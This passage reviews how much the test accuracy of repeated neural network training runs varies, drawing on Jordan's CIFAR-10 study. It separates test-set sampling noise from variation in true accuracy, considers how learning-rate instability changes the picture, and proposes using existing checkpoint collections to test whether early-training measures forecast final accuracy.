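If runs of one configuration finish with nearly the same accuracy, an early signal has little left to predict once the configuration is known. Jordan's 2023 study, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this variation with 60,000 runs of a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 percentage points for 4-epoch runs, 0.19 for 16-epoch runs and 0.15 for 64-epoch runs.

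Part of this variation comes from the limited number of test images. Jordan estimated that part by treating each image as a separate biased coin toss, with the bias given by how often networks misclassify it. If εᵢ is the error rate on image i across runs, and there are n test images, chance alone produces a variance of

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For 64-epoch runs, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost as much as the observed 0.149. The remaining variation is in true accuracy (accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images), which has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A perfect forecast of a network's true accuracy would therefore explain only 5% of the variance in its test accuracy. For complete runs of 4 epochs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, so a perfect forecast would explain 86%.

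Longer training does not seem to reduce the variation indefinitely. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variation between CIFAR-10 runs whether training lasted 50 or 2,000 epochs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) says Picard found a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with half a point between the best and worst.

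When training is less stable, runs differ more in true accuracy, so there is more variation for an early forecast to predict. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of a range of learning rates and found that a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy. Doubling that rate increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold, although the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. At the higher rate, a perfect forecast could explain about a fifth of the variance in test accuracy. The share could be much larger near the boundary where some runs fail, and Naik and colleagues drew many of their configurations from that region.

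Data for testing this already exist. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a collection by Schürholt and colleagues of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training runs of one small convolutional network, with different seeds and weights saved at every epoch. A companion collection has 128 configurations with ten seeds each. Researchers could measure sharpness, the Fisher trace and gradient noise in the early weights, then compare them with final accuracy among runs with identical settings. With 1,000 runs, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09 with test accuracy. If test-set chance accounted for as much of the variation between runs as in Jordan's 64-epoch runs, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 with true accuracy.
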